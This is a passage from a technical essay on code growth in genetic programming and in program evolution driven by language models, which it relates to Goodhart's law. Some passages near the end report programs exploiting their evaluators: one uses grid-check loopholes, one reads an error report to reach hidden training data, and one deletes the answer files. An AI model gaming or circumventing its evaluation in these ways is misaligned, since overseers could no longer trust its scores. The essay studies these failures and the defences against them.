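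In Semenov and colleagues' tests, Lion beat AdamW on a model of 124 million weights when the learning rate rose slowly at the start of training, and large batches also helped. At 720 million weights, however, Lion did poorly even with large batches. Both benchmarks suggest that Lion becomes less competitive as language models grow, though neither tested it on models as large as those in common use.

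Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers could change several times before training ended, as the learning rate fell. This is a problem for any search that relies on short training runs. They recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

The fastest optimizers in their benchmark, including Muon and SOAP, treat the weights in each layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times for small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on multi-billion-weight models. Even so, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for language models, but notes that Muon gets better results in large-scale pretraining.

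A better fitness function probably wouldn't have led Chen and colleagues' search to Muon or SOAP. They acknowledge that their language lacked the functions needed for advanced matrix-based optimizers.

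## Programs evolved with language models

The search that found Lion inserted, deleted and altered statements at random. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, and its successors have a language model write each change instead. The model is given a program and its score, and returns an edited version. Several causes of program growth in classical genetic programming depend on random changes, so they weaken or disappear. But the programs can still pick up useless code and exploit a flawed score.

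### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch (2024) evolves short functions, while Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves whole files. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reproduce this comparison of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
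| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time per evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Programs the model writes | millions | thousands |
| Measures in the score | one | one or several |

Both systems keep the usual cycle of selection and evaluation, but they use a language model to make children, as Liang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoMaestro*. For a mutation, the model reads one parent and proposes a targeted edit. For a crossover, it reads two or more parents and combines ideas from them in a new program.

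Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present *CodeEvolve*, an open-source system in which the model selects a passage of the parent program and writes a replacement. They consider merging two programs in this format too error-prone, because it would require finding compatible passages in both. Their prompts instead include other programs, and sometimes the parent's ancestors, and the model works ideas from them into the parent.

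### Causes of growth when a model writes the edits

Removal bias and crossover length bias both come from swapping random branches, so neither applies when a language model edits the program. Protection should also be weaker, because the model can read the program and choose where to edit.

Programs can still grow by drift if the score ignores length, because an edit that adds 20 useless lines then scores as well as the same edit without them. Useless code can also hitchhike on useful changes more easily than before, because one edit may contain a useful change and several useless ones.

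A language model may cause bloat in a new way, by adding comments, safety checks or a fallback for a case that never arises, none of which a random mutation is likely to produce. But it can also delete useless code. Whether the net effect is more or less bloat depends on the model, the prompt and the task, so it has to be measured in real runs.

### Traces of 121 runs

For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four open systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The runs used five language models on 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and the traces contain 10,672 programs with their parents, prompts and scores. The researchers also built EvoReplay, a tool that can restart a search from any point in a trace, for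 example by sending the same prompt again or changing a program's constants.

In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs started out much longer and stayed about the same length. Both kinds of program grew far less than Langdon's trees.

One likely reason is that the lineages were short. Most edits led to dead ends, so the final program was typically only six edits from the starting program in the mathematical runs and four in the contest runs. Growth of 33% over six edits is about 5% per edit, and at that rate a program would double in length in about 15 edits. The traces therefore don't rule out serious bloat in longer runs.

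The study also doesn't show how much of the added code was useless. EvoReplay can remove parts of a program and run it again, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no results from such tests. Some of the growth was clearly useful. One edit replaced a three-line placeholder with at least 127 lines of optimisation code and raised the score by 0.99.

### Which edits raised the score

A language model labelled each edit with one or more of nine types. To check this, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits.

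Pelleriti and colleagues give odds ratios for the three types of edit most likely to raise the score. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and each ratio is the odds for one type divided by the odds for all other edits. The last column converts each ratio into a probability, using a made-up success rate of 20% for the other edits.

| Type of edit | Edits | Odds ratio | Chance of a higher score |
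|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | 104 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Doing the same work more efficiently | 464 | 1.61 | 29% |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 | 28% |

The figure for libraries is the least reliable. Library edits were rare, and they were the only type the labelling model failed to identify well. Two thirds of all edits also had more than one label, so an improvement attributed to a new library may have come from a new algorithm added in the same edit.

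The most common type of edit only changed numbers, such as a step size. These edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. But a language model may be an inefficient way to make them. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate model to choose the next values to try. With 24 evaluations each, 22 of the 36 programs improved. Tuning matched or beat the best score of the whole run for 13 of the 15 programs where they made that comparison. In one run, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

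The researchers also sent each of the prompts behind 36 notable programs, mostly ones with new best scores, to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score. Finding a new best program therefore depends partly on luck in sampling, even when the prompt already contains most of what the model needs.

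### Deleted lines that return

In a typical run, about 30% of added lines matched lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line came back within five iterations, disappeared again and returned a second time.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the returning lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ from deleted ones only in numbers, comments or spacing. The share of exact copies must therefore be lower. The share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing, which gives each new line more chances to match.

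Repeatedly adding and deleting the same line wastes model calls, but it isn't bloat, because it doesn't make the program permanently longer. The researchers suggest that showing the model what earlier edits deleted might reduce the waste.

### Program length as a measure of diversity

Several of these systems store programs in a MAP-Elites grid. Each dimension is a property of the program, and each cell keeps only the best-scoring program with that combination of properties. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) name program length and code complexity as examples of properties that AlphaEvolve can use.

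Using length in this way is not parsimony pressure. In this invented example, the grid has three cells:

| Program | Length | Score | Cell | Kept in the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 lines | 5 | under 100 lines | yes |
| B | 150 lines | 7 | 100–199 lines | yes |
| C | 250 lines | 6 | 200–299 lines | yes |
| D | 280 lines | 5 | 200–299 lines | no |

Program C is longer than B and scores lower, but it survives because it competes only with other long programs. The grid prevents short and long programs from replacing each other.

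*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenEvolve's default settings, which include code length as a grid dimension and a limit of 10,000 characters. OpenEvolve also suggests simplifying any program longer than 500 characters. It sets the boundaries between cells from the shortest and longest programs so far, so one very long program can make the grid coarser. With ten cells and programs of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, each cell covers 200 characters. Adding a 10,000-character program widens each cell to 900 characters, so the original range fits into three cells.

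For their own experiments, Peng and colleagues replaced code length with properties of the task and turned off the suggestion to simplify, because length wasn't part of their score. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, tried code complexity as a second dimension in preliminary runs and found no benefit. None of this shows whether a length dimension limits bloat. Testing that would require comparing program lengths in runs with and without it.

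### Equations with terms that barely matter

Peng and colleagues come closer to measuring redundant code. They tested four language-model systems on 12 problems with known equations, limiting each formula to 30 nodes. One was their own, AgenticEvolve, in which the model can run experiments on a program before submitting it for evaluation. They called an extra term negligible if its size stayed below a thousandth of the target's standard deviation.

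| System | Exact equation | Right equation plus negligible terms | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| SR-Scientist | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LLM-SR | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Of the 26 equations with the right structure, 11 had extra terms. In all five of AgenticEvolve's cases, the search had also found the exact equation, but the final selection kept the longer one. The selection first dropped every formula whose error was more than 1.5 times the lowest, then weighed error against size. This cutoff can exclude a shorter formula even when both errors are far too small to matter.

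These terms change the output slightly, so they are not strictly non-effective code, and at least one had a purpose. In an equation for population growth, SR-Scientist replaced the time t with t − sin(κ(t − 1))/κ, where κ is about 532. The extra term corrected for rounding in the stored time values. The corrected equation also had a lower error than the exact equation on separate test data (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ compared with 1.7 × 10⁻¹²), presumably because those times were rounded in the same way. Testing on held-out data can't reveal that a program fits a flaw in the data if the held-out data have the same flaw.

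### What an edit costs

When a language model writes the edits, a longer program also uses more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. The prompt includes the program, often along with others of similar length. If the model rewrites the whole program, it outputs all of it again, while a targeted edit contains only the passages that change.

Dividing the token totals in Pelleriti and colleagues' traces by the number of model calls gives these averages:

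| Tasks | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 8,100 | 4,100 |
| Programming contests | 21,600 | 4,600 |

The prompts for the contest tasks were 2.7 times as long as those for the mathematical tasks, mainly because the programs were longer, but the answers were almost the same length. More than half of the tokens the models wrote in the traces were reasoning, not code. Peng and colleagues list prices of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for one cheap model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At those prices, a call would cost about 0.37 cents for a mathematical task and about 0.60 cents for a contest task, an increase of about 60% from the longer prompts.

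Reasoning can affect cost far more than program length does. With the same DeepSeek model, OpenEvolve generated 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly for reasoning, while AgenticEvolve generated about 1,000 because it could test its ideas by running code. AgenticEvolve sent its growing conversation with every request, but 99% of the tokens it sent were cached by the provider, and this model's price for cached tokens is 50 times lower.

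*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports a small run in which the model read and rewrote a complete program in each iteration. Early iterations cost about $1 each, and most later ones cost $2 to $4. Longer programs may explain the increase, but Sander doesn't report their length, and the prompt also included a history of earlier ideas. The last nine iterations cost $22.76 of the $27.72 total and raised the combined score only from 59.96 to 59.98. The run beat ten published packing records, but the starting program had already beaten all ten.

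### Time limits and short evaluations

In most of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, each program was a search method with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score was the quality of the best mathematical object it found in that time. Any time a bloated program spends on useless operations leaves less for the search but doesn't lengthen the evaluation. The time limit therefore turns slowness into a lower score, as the limit on loop passes did for Wolfson and colleagues.

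AlphaEvolve's programs also start from the best object found so far. This favors broad searches at first and fine adjustments later, so a late program may do badly if it has to start from nothing. The final result can depend on the whole chain of programs.

Gorantala and colleagues evolved code for fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, and scored each candidate by its running time on a TPU. One evolved program left out a step that converted numbers to another format. The original format could represent all the values, from 0 to 255, so the conversion did not affect the result. Removing it reduced the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The step was semantically non-effective code, and selection favoured removing it because a shorter running time improved the score.

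Kravatskiy and colleagues saved time by using a shorter evaluation during the search than at the end. Their task was to pack equal hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon. Each program supplied three functions, which create, improve and disturb a packing. During the search, each program called its improvement function up to 175 times on packings of 11 hexagons, with a limit of five minutes. The final test made up to 2,600 calls and used other numbers of hexagons.

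The short evaluation was a good proxy for this kind of program. The winner also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further evolution. The best program from a standard search on the same small task produced a packing directly, and its hexagons overlapped when the researchers tried it on more than 11.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes "cheated" by exploiting loopholes in their checks. One kind of loophole arose when a rule applied everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points. Suppose a function must be positive for every x from 0 to 1, and the evaluator checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of these points, but it breaks the rule because it falls to −1 halfway between them.

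A finer grid helps only until the search finds a wave that oscillates faster. A more reliable fix uses a limit, L, on how steep the function can be. If the points are a distance h apart, a value above L × h/2 at every point guarantees that the function is positive between them. In the example, L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so the evaluator would require values above 3.1 and reject the cosine.

Other programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the setup. A milder misfit arose when AlphaEvolve had to construct certain sets of points for many different primes. It reproduced a known construction and improved on it slightly, using tricks that happened to work well for small primes.

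For the programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' traces, the search used public tests, and the researchers later scored 30 of the results on private ones. In nine cases, the private score fell even though the public score rose. Six of these losses were 69 rating points or fewer and may be little more than noise, but the other three ranged from 489 to 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

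A program scored on speed can raise its score by skipping part of the work. Gorantala and colleagues therefore rejected any program that failed their correctness tests, however fast it was. For one encryption scheme, the tests encrypted random inputs, ran the program, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. Because the inputs were random, a program couldn't pass by storing a list of answers. A person also reviewed the best program before adding it to the software library, because there is still no automatic way to prove that such a program is equivalent to the original.

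Peng and colleagues describe a program that bypassed the evaluator. The score measured how well an equation fitted the training data, which the model wasn't supposed to access directly in this version of the system. But when a program failed, the system returned the full error report, which included the location of the evaluator's files. A later program used this location to find the training data.

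Error reports can also leak data without revealing a location. A program could calculate the average of the hidden data and then raise an error with that number in the message. Peng and colleagues fixed both problems by returning only the type of error and the line where it occurred, plus a message if the evaluator had rejected the program. They then repeated the affected runs. Models still tried to reach hidden data in the final runs, but an audit found no successful attempt. However, the programs ran as ordinary processes on the host machine, so the restrictions depended on rules and later checks. Enforcing them would require a sandbox in which the operating system blocks access to the files.

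## What the cases share, and whether bloat is an instance of Goodhart's law

Some searches produced longer and longer programs that worked as well as the earlier ones. Others produced programs that scored well but failed at the real task, whatever their length. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the score left out | Crossover | Did growth raise the score? | Did the target suffer? | Who paid |
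|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial ant | program length | not needed | no, once progress stalled | only in running cost | the search, in computing time |
| Crossover experiments on trees | program length | yes | mostly no | only in running cost | the search, in computing time |
| Six-bit multiplexer | program length | yes | no, the programs were already perfect | only in running cost | the search, until incremental evaluation skipped most of the work |
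| Formulas with size control | running time | yes | yes, in part | accuracy was lower than in the race | users, in accuracy |
| Surrogates | errors in the predictions | not relevant | no growth involved | yes, at false optima | the designer, who got a poor solution |
| AutoML-Zero | behaviour on larger inputs | no | sometimes | yes, for some programs | researchers, who repaired the code by hand |
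| Lion | larger models and longer training | no | not the redundant statements | yes, late in many runs | researchers, in tests on larger tasks |
| Language-model edits | length and untested inputs | through prompts | sometimes | yes, where checks had loopholes | whoever bought the tokens and fixed the checks |

Programs grew in three searches without crossover, so crossover can't be a necessary cause. The target suffered most clearly where the score came from a smaller task, a fitted model or an incomplete set of checks. In the ant and multiplexer runs the score covered the whole task, and programs grew anyway. (Very large trees also became hard to improve.)

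### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They count evolutionary selection among the pressures that can do this, and they describe four variants:

- Regressional: the score contains some error, so selection favours lucky programs as well as good ones. Gillard and colleagues' noisy learning tasks fit, because a program with one lucky evaluation could win tournaments it should have lost.
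- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The neural network that stood in for the Ackley function fits, since it was reliable near its training points and had a false minimum elsewhere.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching.
- Adversarial: an agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

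Causal failures are rare in program search. Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, explains that choosing an algorithm by its test results doesn't change how well the algorithm performs. The argument depends on the test staying intact when a candidate runs. The nearest thing to a causal failure comes from an old anecdote, told in full below, in which an evolved program deleted the files that held the right answers.

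The adversarial variant needs an agent with goals, which a random mutation doesn't have. The closest case is the program in Peng and colleagues' experiments that used an error report to find the hidden training data, because a language model wrote it when asked for better scores. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this a cobra effect, their name for an incentive that leads an agent to raise the measure in a way the designer hadn't considered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its language models still too weak for adversarial strategies.

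### How much the winner is really worth

In a simple model of the regressional variant, each program's score is its true value plus an independent error, with all three measured from their averages. If value and error follow the same normal distribution, each accounts for half of a given score on average. A program that scores 40 points above average therefore has an expected true value 20 points above average.

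More generally, if a is the variance of the value and b the variance of the error,

expected value = score × a / (a + b)

Suppose value and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 1,000 programs then scores about 45.8 points above average, but its expected value is 22.9, which is also what a fresh evaluation would give on average. The highest value among the programs is about 32.4, so noise makes the search's gain nearly 30% smaller than it would be with perfect selection. Averaging four evaluations of each program cuts the error variance b to a quarter and raises the winner's expected value to 29.0.

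The highest-scoring program is still the best choice here, though its score overstates its value. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends estimating that value with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's, which is the reason for keeping separate test data.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow value and error to be correlated. With c as their covariance, the factor for very high scores becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). If a is 100, b is 400 and c is −150, the factor is −0.25, so the top scorers are worse than average. But when the distributions are normal, the factor is the same at every score, so higher scores would have meant lower average value from the start. Regression with normal errors therefore can't explain meta-overfitting, in which performance on the larger task first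 improved and then got worse. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats many cases of overfitting as extremal, which fits Lion's searches better.

With other distributions of error, value can fall as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected value stops rising beyond a certain score but doesn't fall. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the value's distribution, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good program.

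A fitness function with a loophole tends to have nearly zero error for most programs and enormous error for the few that exploit the loophole.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors have thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between score and value, the selected share should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), which is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Similarly, in Hildebrandt and Branke's factory experiments, keeping the better half of the candidates by predicted score helped, but keeping the top tenth led to worse final results. Nobody has checked whether their surrogate's errors had thick tails, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

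Errors can be harmful even without thick tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the error tends to be larger when the value is small. The expected value of the top scorers then falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail.

### When a better score starts to do harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how reversals can happen without any random error. In reinforcement learning, a system uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction through it.

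In a simplified version, two quantities, x and y, can't be negative and can't add up to more than 9. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. From x = y = 0, the proxy rises fastest when x increases twice as fast as y.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the limit | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

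At first both rewards rise. Once the path reaches the limit, the proxy can rise only if x replaces y, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 data points from tests of many small environments and pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The drop was less likely when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions.

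They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward drops. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, and it stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below a threshold that depends on the angle. In the example, the gain falls from 2.24 to 0.71 at the limit, and the threshold is 1.34, so training stops with the true reward at 12. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it is conservative and on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

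The rule doesn't carry over directly to program search, where a small edit can change everything a program does and there is no smooth path to follow. In the search that produced Lion, Chen and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by testing programs on larger tasks.

Other formal results concern whether a safe proxy exists. Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems and corrects one. If the possible policies include a continuous range, every useful unhackable proxy must rank all of them exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition.

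Programs below a length limit form a finite set, so the impossibility theorem needn't apply to them. However, the theorem for finite sets doesn't give a designer a way to recognise a safe proxy without knowing the true reward. A hackable proxy can also turn out to be harmless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the policy that optimisation finds will be good or bad.

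*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that even a crude proxy can improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Lion's search is a modest practical example of the second result, since scores from tiny models led to an optimiser that beat AdamW on images.

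### Bloat as an omitted cost

Bloat can be seen as an instance of Goodhart's law because designers care about computing time and memory as well as right answers, but most fitness functions count only right answers. Selection then does nothing to limit the time and memory that programs use.

Suppose that a designer of multiplexer programs values each correct case at one point and each node at minus 0.001 points, and that all the evolved trees below are correct. The starting tree is invented, and the other trees' sizes come from Langdon's runs.

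| Program | Nodes | Score | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting tree | 15 | 32 | 32.0 |
| Tree from generation 500 | 16,831 | 64 | 47.2 |
| Effective part of that tree | 141 | 64 | 63.9 |
| Largest tree from generation 4,000 | 328,723 | 64 | −264.7 |

The value rises while the search learns the task and falls as the trees grow, although the score never drops. This is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

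Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, seem to offer formal support. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy further.

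One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

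For bloat, the counted attribute would be accuracy and the omitted one small size. The proof then requires that letting programs grow makes them more accurate. Sometimes it does, as when a language model replaced a short placeholder with a much longer routine that raised the score. But bloat is growth without a matching gain in fitness, so this trade-off is absent when growth counts as bloat. The multiplexer trees, for example, kept growing after generation 312, when no higher score was possible.

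A defender of the Goodhart view could reply that extra code helps in another way, by making a program's children more likely to work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews a biological model in which having viable offspring matters more than immediate fitness. A type on a high, narrow fitness peak can lose to a type on a lower, broader one because mutation ruins more of the first type's offspring. Suppose a short program leaves 2 children per generation and 70% of them work, while a longer program with a slightly lower score leaves 1.8 and 90% of them work. The short program's line multiplies by 1.4 each generation and the longer one's by 1.62, so the longer programs take over.

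This explains how selection can favour idle code. It also weakens the analogy with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser, which raises the proxy by sacrificing an attribute the proxy omits. Here, programs with lower scores can spread through the population because they are copied more reliably.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises more general doubts about the theorem. He observes that the harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In one of his examples, the things of value are happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That leaves someone who started with 2 units of each slightly better off, but someone who started with 3 of each worse off.

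A size limit sets a floor of this kind by capping how much value can be lost to a program's size. Under the values in the multiplexer table, a correct tree is worth more than the starting tree until it reaches about 32,000 nodes. Bloat would therefore waste some value under a limit of 10,000 nodes but could never leave the designer worse off than at the start, whereas under Langdon's limit of a million nodes it could.

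Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes negative side effects from reward hacking, and this distinction suits bloat better than the theorem does. A negative side effect occurs when a robot reaches its destination but knocks over a vase on the way, because its fitness function had no penalty for breakage. In reward hacking, the system maximises its fitness without achieving the goal, like a cleaning robot that makes new messes in order to clean them up. A correct multiplexer with 300,000 idle nodes resembles the robot that broke the vase, because it achieves its goal and the idle nodes are a side effect.

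### Growth when the score is the task

The argument against the Goodhart view is that the scores in the ant and multiplexer problems correctly measured performance on the tasks, and more optimisation didn't make them less accurate. The scores had never measured how much computation a program used, so there was no relationship between the two for optimisation to destroy.

Bloat can still count as an instance of Goodhart's law if the target includes cost, as in the priced example. But every practical score leaves something out, so almost any unwanted result of a search would then count too. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* similarly argues that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional variant is very broad.

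Bloat also needn't raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example of growth that does. In its example, longer answers from a language model tend to be better because they are more informative, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Selection for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better. The extra length itself raises the reward, whereas an idle branch in a multiplexer tree adds nothing to the score.

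The strongest evidence that the score isn't sufficient to cause bloat comes from experiments that kept the score the same and changed something else. In Langdon's hill-climbing experiments, programs grew with unbiased mutation but not with length-neutral mutation. Size-fair crossover reduced growth considerably. *The Root Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* reports that simple changes to the selection procedure eliminated bloat without hurting performance.

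The full form of Price's theorem, which Harris derives, helps to separate the causes:

change in mean length = effect of selection + effect of copying

The effect of selection is positive if longer programs leave more children. The effect of copying is positive if children are longer than their parents on average. The score influences both effects because it helps decide which programs become parents, but either effect can be positive even if longer programs are no better at the task. In the late multiplexer runs, the effect of selection was positive because the few broken programs tended to be small. In AutoML-Zero, the effect of copying was negative because removals outnumbered insertions, so growth had to come from selection.

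The case against calling bloat an instance of Goodhart's law is also limited, because programs stopped growing in the experiments that switched selection off. The number of possible programs at each length and the way programs are varied determine which changes are available, and selection against damaged programs determines which changes accumulate. Growth can continue because the score doesn't penalize length, but this doesn't explain why programs get longer in the first place.

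### The deleted target files

Researchers in evolutionary computation tell an anecdote about a gamed score. A fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran. The comparison gave full marks when it found no file, so every other program got a perfect score too.

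This failure depended entirely on the scoring procedure. If the files had been kept intact or write-protected, trying to delete them would have gained nothing, whatever the mutation operator. The program could be short, and a length penalty might even have favoured it over a longer program that solved the task.

Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors implies that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness, evolution will select for deception along with capability. He suggests that purely objective criteria could reduce this risk. The criterion in this story, comparing an output with a stored file, is about as objective as a criterion can be, but the program could still tamper with the file.

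Suspicious results aren't always exploits. Babak Hodjat tested a system for distributed evolution on a multiplexer problem, and it produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but the programs met the target, passing every possible case. They needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

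### Four tests

Four questions separate these failures. Here "true objective" means doing the whole task correctly, with running cost left out.

| What happened | Would it happen with the true objective? | Does length raise the score? | Does the target fall, apart from cost? | Does charging for cost stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant programs grew | yes | no | no | yes |
| Trees grew in the crossover experiments | yes | mostly no | no | largely |
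| Multiplexer trees grew | yes | no | no | yes |
| Formulas grew without size control | not tested | partly | no | yes, with some loss of accuracy |
| A search settled on a surrogate's false optimum | no | not relevant | yes | no |
| AutoML-Zero tied the learning rate to input size | probably not | no | yes | no |
| Redundant statements filled Lion's search | probably | no | no | not tested |
| Lion's search meta-overfitted | no | not shown | yes | not tested |
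| Language models lengthened programs | probably | sometimes | not shown | not tested |
| Programs from language models used loopholes | no | no | yes | no |
| A program deleted the target files | no | no | yes | no |

The cases fall into two fairly distinct groups. False optima, coupled learning rates, meta-overfitting and loopholes depend on a gap between the score and the task, so Goodhart's law describes them well. The growth of ant programs and multiplexer trees doesn't depend on such a gap and is better described as a side effect of selection in a space where most equivalent programs are long and long programs tend to survive copying.

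Penalising length is the weakest of the tests. Poli and McPhee's penalty held multiplexer trees at a chosen average size, but they calculated it to cancel any tendency of selection to favour length, whatever its source. It would work equally well against protection, removal bias or a reward for length, so its success doesn't show that the lack of a penalty caused the growth.

Whether bloat counts as Goodhart's law also depends on how the target is defined. If the true objective includes the computing resources a program uses, a score that matched it would have penalized nodes and held down the growth in the ant and multiplexer cases. A designer who is paying for the computing has good reason to define the target that way. Calling the growth an instance of Goodhart's law is then defensible, as long as this isn't taken to mean that the programs grew in order to score better.

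The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. AutoML-Zero limited the length of its programs, but learning rates tied to the input size still evolved. In Lion's search, skipping the redundant statements saved nearly all the compute they used but did not change the overfitting to small tasks.
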